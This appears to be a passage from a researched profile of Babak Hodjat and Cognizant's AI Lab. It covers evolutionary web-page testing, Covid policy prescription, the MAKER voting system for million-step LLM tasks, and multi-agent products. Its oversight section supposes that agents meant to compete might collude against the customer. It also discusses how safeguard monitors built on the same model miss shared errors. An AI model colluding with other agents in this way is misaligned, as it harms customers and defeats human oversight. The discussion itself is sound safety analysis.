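Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin already known for evolving neural networks, led much of the published work on Ascend. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Miikkulainen, 2026), he joined Sentient as a fellow in 2015, became vice president of research in 2017 and was chief technology officer in 2018. He kept his university post throughout. Hodjat was not an author of the first Ascend paper, *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017), but he co-authored a longer article in 2020.

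A conventional test might compare two or three versions of a page. With Ascend, the customer lists the elements that can change, such as the headline, button colour and layout, and the options for each. Nine elements with four options each would give 262,144 possible pages. Ascend treats each page as a list of choices and shows a few dozen versions to real visitors. It uses each version's conversion rate as its fitness score, then combines and varies the versions with the highest scores.

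Typical conversion rates are 1 to 4%, so Ascend needs about 2,000 visitors to estimate the rate for one page. Miikkulainen writes in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) that Ascend usually beats the original design within 10 to 20 generations. With 30 pages per generation, that would take 600,000 to 1.2 million visitors, so the method is best suited to busy sites.

Luck can also affect which web page appears to perform best. At a true conversion rate of 2%, a page shown to 2,000 people should produce about 40 customers. But two equally good pages could easily get 34 and 46, making the second look 35% better. The winning page therefore needs a fresh test against the original before anyone can trust the size of its improvement.

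Miikkulainen reports that Ascend routinely improved conversion by 10 to 200% across hundreds of web interfaces, while the 2017 paper gives a range of 20 to 200%. These are presumably relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a rate of 2% to 2.2%. Both ranges come from people who developed the product. In one published example, Ascend redesigned a clear, restrained sign-up box made by humans, using neon colours, strong contrast and bold text. Miikkulainen sees this as a creative solution that designers would have missed. It may also show the limits of optimising for sign-ups alone, since a company might also care how a page affects its reputation.

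Evolution may have an advantage over the Taguchi method, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of each element separately. One element's effect can depend on another, as when yellow text works well on a dark background but is unreadable on white. Ascend tests whole pages and can keep combinations that work. Jiang, Legrand and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations in *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (2018). Simulations suit this question because the researchers know which page is best, but the results depend on how strongly they make the elements interact.

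### The break-up of Sentient

Cognizant bought "certain assets" of Sentient in December 2018, according to a ZDNet article that Cognizant later quoted. By the time the article appeared in February 2019, Hodjat was Cognizant's vice president for Evolutionary AI. The assets included patent rights. Shahrzad and Hodjat invented the improved age layers, and Sentient's Barbados company owned the patent application when it was published in November 2018. Cognizant owned the patent when it was granted in 2022.

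Ascend went to a separate company, Evolv. In Cognizant AI Lab's *Evolutionary AI Research Publications*, the product's name is "Sentient Ascend" in a 2018 paper and "Ascend by Evolv" in the 2020 article. Hodjat describes Evolv as a spin-off and says many people use its product today.

He also says the company spun off Sentient Investment Management because its founders wanted to concentrate on technology. He does not mention how much money the fund managed or what became of it. Research on trading continued after the sale to Cognizant. In *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and colleagues (2019) evolved strategies on five years of historical data and checked how closely the strategies' results on that data matched those on unseen data. This is a better test than past profits alone, though it involved no live trading.

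Miikkulainen moved to Cognizant in 2018 as associate vice president of Evolutionary AI. Shahrzad and two other Sentient-era co-authors, Elliot Meyerson and Olivier Francon, probably moved too, since the Cognizant lab lists a 2020 paper they wrote with Hodjat and Miikkulainen. By August 2019 Cognizant was selling an evolutionary AI service called LEAF. In its brochure *Evolutionary AI* (2019), the company suggested using LEAF for both stock trading and website design.

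## Research and public views at Cognizant

Hodjat started at Cognizant as vice president for Evolutionary AI and later became chief technology officer for AI. He still had that title in February 2025, when he published *AI's future is shaped by AI agents but driven by human ingenuity*, and in an HFS interview that seems to date from May, *Meet Babak, one of agentic’s original inventors*. Press reports were calling him Chief AI Officer by December 2025, as did an April release from Cognizant (2026), so the change probably came in the second half of 2025. One of Cognizant's biographies of him still uses the older title, and Reuters may have taken its photo caption from there.

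That biography also calls Dejima's work "the technology behind Apple's Siri". In another Cognizant biography the technology only "helped form the foundation" for Siri.

Hodjat leads the Cognizant AI Lab with Risto Miikkulainen. The company opened a laboratory in San Francisco in 2024 and another in Bengaluru, India, in 2025. Most of its staff work in India.

### Evolving policies against a surrogate model

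At Sentient, Hodjat's team could test web pages on real visitors and trading rules on past prices, but many decisions can't be tested in either way. A government can't try dozens of school-closure policies to find out which works best, and its records show only what happened under the policy it chose.

For problems like this, the lab uses evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription. The team first trains a surrogate model on past data to predict the outcome of a decision in a given situation. It then evolves "prescriptors", policies that take in a situation and return a decision. The team uses the surrogate's predictions to score each policy's fitness, so it can evaluate large numbers of policies without trying any of them in the real world.

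Miikkulainen, Hodjat and colleagues applied the method to Covid-19 in *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020). Their surrogate predicted new cases in a country from its recent cases and the restrictions in force. They evolved prescriptors towards two goals, few cases and light restrictions, and got a range of policies that balanced the two differently. Restrictions on schools and workplaces seemed to matter most. Some policies alternated restrictions over time instead of keeping them constant.

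The main limit is that policies were scored on the surrogate's predictions rather than on real outcomes. The surrogate was trained on only the first months of data, and governments had often brought in several restrictions at once, which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart. Evolution can make this worse because it selects the policies that score best, and a policy can score well because of a mistake in the surrogate. Suggestions that few countries had tried, such as an on-off schedule, therefore most need a real test.

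In March 2026 the lab received a patent on a related idea, in which evolution starts from strategies people designed and improves them as conditions change. Starting there might keep the search closer to policies somebody has already thought through.

### MAKER: a million steps without an error

The lab's best-known recent result concerns long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right still makes a mistake about once every hundred steps on average, and in some tasks one mistake ruins everything after it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system called MAKER that is meant to solve this problem. Hodjat is one of the paper's nine authors.

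They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had reported earlier in 2025 that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

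MAKER assigns each move to a separate LLM agent. The agent receives the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The agent replies with a move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. No agent sees the rest of the history, so there is less to confuse it.

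Several agents attempt each move independently, and their replies count as votes. Voting continues until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong replies agree with one another. The chance of completing s steps without an error is then

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that is right 99.8% of the time, this gives:

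| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Expected wrong decisions in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | 2,097 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 0.008 | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate about 500-fold, so the required lead grows very slowly as the task gets longer, and the total number of model calls grows only a little faster than the number of steps. This depends on keeping the steps small. If each agent had to produce a long run of moves, two agents would rarely give exactly the same answer, and the number of calls needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

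The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. To make them more so, MAKER discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or word fragments) before counting votes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. An earlier version of the software tried to repair badly formatted replies, as programmers usually do. But the reasoning in those replies was often wrong too, and Meyerson and colleagues found that repairing them led to more cases in which the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

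They ran the full puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. They had estimated that it would be much cheaper for this job than the other commercial models they tried. With k set to 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Most steps needed three votes or a few more, but step 10,241 took 18. The paper prints two of the wrong replies. In both, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. The correct answer eventually won the vote, but a slightly stronger tendency to misread that position could have ended the run.

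The result is an impressive demonstration of reliability, but the agents had very little to work out because the researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, which made it easy to measure the model's error rate and choose k. Most office work doesn't come with a strategy, defined steps or known answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle almost instantly. They chose it to study whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one.

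They did make a start on the harder problem with a preliminary experiment in which agents split multiplication problems into smaller ones themselves, voting on how to split them. With enough votes, the agents solved all the five-digit by five-digit problems in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is still a long way from planning a project, because multiplication has an agreed right answer.

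### Hard steps and newer models

Voting can correct a model's occasional mistakes, but not one that it makes nearly every time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such a mistake in Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of coloured pieces must swap places along a row. They gave each move to a separate call of the model and required a lead of three votes, much as MAKER does, but didn't discard suspect replies.

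OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces on each side and 96% of the time with 16. With 15 it never succeeded, although the solution has only 255 moves. It got a few "hard steps" there wrong more than half the time, and at that error rate, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

This is a serious objection to MAKER as a general method, but there may be ways around it. Many of the errors came from miscounting long rows of identical pieces, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent these errors. Different models also tended to fail on different steps, so a mixed group of voters could do better. Meyerson and colleagues had proposed using more varied agents for the same reason. Pushkin and Abbé's own solution had agents predict eight moves ahead when they disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions.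 This raised GPT-5.2's success with 15 pieces from zero to 100%, but used between five and six times as many tokens.

The 2025 premise that single models break down after a few hundred steps was already out of date for the best models at the time. In September, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of a simpler task in one turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smallest possible step also isn't always best for a strong model. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, GPT-5.2 did better on the harder puzzles when it could take as many steps as it liked before restarting than when it had to stop after each one.

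Models continued to fail at long puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often dropped by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. Most of the models dated from 2025, so the exact sizes are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. Puzzle tests that forbid outside tools also leave out the obvious remedy of writing a program. Pushkin and Abbé mention earlier work in which models that couldn't list all the moves could still write a program to do it.

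### Networks of agents as a product

Cognizant also builds multi-agent systems for customers and has released its software for building them, the Neuro AI Multi-Agent Accelerator, as open source. Each agent represents a database, a program or a department's responsibilities, and the agents pass requests to one another in ordinary language. The design resembles AAOSA but uses LLMs instead of keyword tables, so designers no longer have to anticipate every phrase, though they still have to divide the work among the agents.

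Hodjat's favourite example is a request for time off that also affects an employee's pay. Separate agents for human resources and payroll would each cover half the problem, so they need to exchange information. He told HFS that Cognizant also uses agents to answer requests for proposals, in which potential customers invite bids. The agents break down the request, find similar past work, suggest a team and draft a reply. He said speed and accuracy had improved, but gave no figures.

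In Tahawultech.com's interview *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*, published after MAKER, Hodjat credits a multi-agent system launched on the company's intranet in mid-2025 with a 45% reduction in incident tickets, across 11 million inquiries. The figure is Cognizant's own, and he doesn't say what period it covers or what else changed. The drop also doesn't show that employees got answers, since some may have stopped filing tickets because they gave up.

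### From weak AI to strong AI

Hodjat thinks agents now serve almost the opposite purpose from the one they served in the 1990s. In *How to ensure the safety of modern AI agents and multi-agent systems* (2025), he writes that AI was then too weak for the real world, so agents showed promise only in simple environments such as the early, mostly text-based internet. LLMs can handle far more, and the difficulty is keeping them within bounds. He described an agent to HFS as a model plus code that the customer controls. The code determines which tools the model can use and how far it can act alone, which "brings control to the 'black box' of LLMs". Web Summit's *The agentic future of business*, an AI-generated summary of a talk he gave in 2025, connects the two periods in much the same way.

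In his January 2025 article, Hodjat also recommends dividing work among agents because a single LLM can't follow a large body of complicated instructions or reason well enough about too many different tasks. This argument depends on the models' limitations, so it becomes weaker as they improve. The argument based on control should last longer. Even so, a company can limit the tools of one capable agent and log what it does without dividing it into many agents, and every extra agent adds another place where communication can fail.

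He makes a related case against what he calls the "god model", a single AI that does everything. He told HFS that such a model's knowledge of the world is fixed when its training ends, and that a business can't hand risky decisions in finance or healthcare to a black box because nobody would be accountable for them. The first point seems overstated, since a model can look up new information with the same tools that Hodjat gives his agents. The second is stronger, but it also applies to a network of agents. If five agents contributed to a bad loan decision, working out who was responsible may be harder than with one.

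Part of Hodjat's answer is that people can read what the agents write to each other. He conceded to Tech Brew (2024) that an LLM is not inherently explainable, but added that it can explain its reasoning. The messages are useful as a record, but the explanations deserve less trust because, as Utsho and colleagues point out, a model can produce a fluent, convincing account of reasoning that is wrong.

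These opinions also suit his employer. In February 2026, when investors feared that tools from Anthropic and others would replace IT services firms, Hodjat told Reuters that the fears were "overblown". He argued that businesses were far from being able to rely on one all-purpose agent and needed help fitting AI into their systems. "That mapping is our job," he said. Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar, has since called agentic AI the biggest business opportunity since digitisation (Gandharv, 2026, *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*). If businesses use many small agents that someone has to connect and supervise, Cognizant will have plenty of work. Hodjat favoured agents long before he worked there, so there is no reason to doubt his sincerity. But his forecast that customers will keep needing firms like his should carry less weight than his technical arguments.

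### Oversight and the risks of many agents

Hodjat warns that agents can go wrong because LLMs invent things and misread ambiguous language, and he writes that "what we gain in robustness we can lose in consistency". He thinks their usual competence adds to the danger because people stop checking their work. He recommends fixed rules that can override an agent, human approval for riskier actions, and "safeguard" agents that watch the others. He told HFS that at Cognizant, an agent sends a request to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold.

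The threshold is sensible, but it catches only errors made with low confidence. On Pushkin and Abbé's hard steps, the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, so a check based on agreement between its replies would have accepted it. Similarly, safeguard agents that use the same LLM as the agents they monitor may miss the same errors. Using a different model as the monitor would help, and would fit Hodjat's advice to businesses not to depend on one supplier.

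Hodjat has less to offer on failures that arise between agents. He notes that agents from different organisations may not trust each other and may even be adversaries, and he calls for standards and trust protocols. But a group of agents can do harm even when each one does its job correctly, and checking each agent separately would miss this. For example, a purchasing agent and a pricing agent might each respond sensibly to the other and together drive a price to an absurd level. Agents that are supposed to compete might also learn to cooperate at the customer's expense.

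Meyerson and colleagues are more optimistic in the MAKER paper. They argue that agents with one tiny task each are easier to confine and audit, and have less opportunity to collude. They also expect small models to carry fewer of the risks of powerful ones. Their view is plausible for agents that move disks, but less reassuring when the task itself is harmful. An agent that sees only one step cannot recognise what it is helping with, so whoever designs the steps would have to catch the problem.

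Hodjat wants people to keep that final responsibility. In the January 2025 article, he expects humans to remain "the sole bearers of responsibility" for the foreseeable future and says they should approve higher-risk actions. In the Tahawultech.com interview, he describes oversight as "human-on-the-loop", which usually means supervising a system and stepping in when necessary rather than approving each action. The two positions are consistent if people approve the few consequential decisions and supervise the rest. Someone still has to decide which decisions need approval, and people who approve hundreds of good ones may become as complacent as the users Hodjat worries about.

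### General AI

Hodjat expects general AI to need several fundamental breakthroughs. He told Tahawultech.com that LLMs still struggle to retain memories and to keep learning while in use. He had earlier told HFS that businesses waiting for an all-purpose model would wait ten years for something that might never be stable. His predictions warrant some caution, since he admits in his February 2025 article that he never imagined generative AI would come so far in his lifetime.

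The MAKER paper, which he co-wrote, has a rather different emphasis. It says that today's LLMs have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems, provided that people organise them well. The two positions are compatible if memory and learning can come from the surrounding system. Agents can already keep notes and consult them later, for example. But then the breakthroughs may be engineering ones, and general AI could arrive sooner than his interviews suggest.

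### Patents

Both of Cognizant's biographies credit Hodjat with 39 issued US patents, while Wikipedia gives 21. Neither biography lists the patents, so the difference is hard to explain, but searching the patent office's records by inventor could settle it. The higher figure may be out of date, because Cognizant names Hodjat among the researchers behind three patents granted in February and March 2026. It does not say which researchers are named on which patent.

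The same release lists 65 US patents for the AI Lab as a whole. That total probably includes some of Hodjat's own patents, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. The worldwide total is less clear because the headline lists "88 International Patents" in addition to the 65, while the text gives 88 "globally", which could include the 65 US patents.
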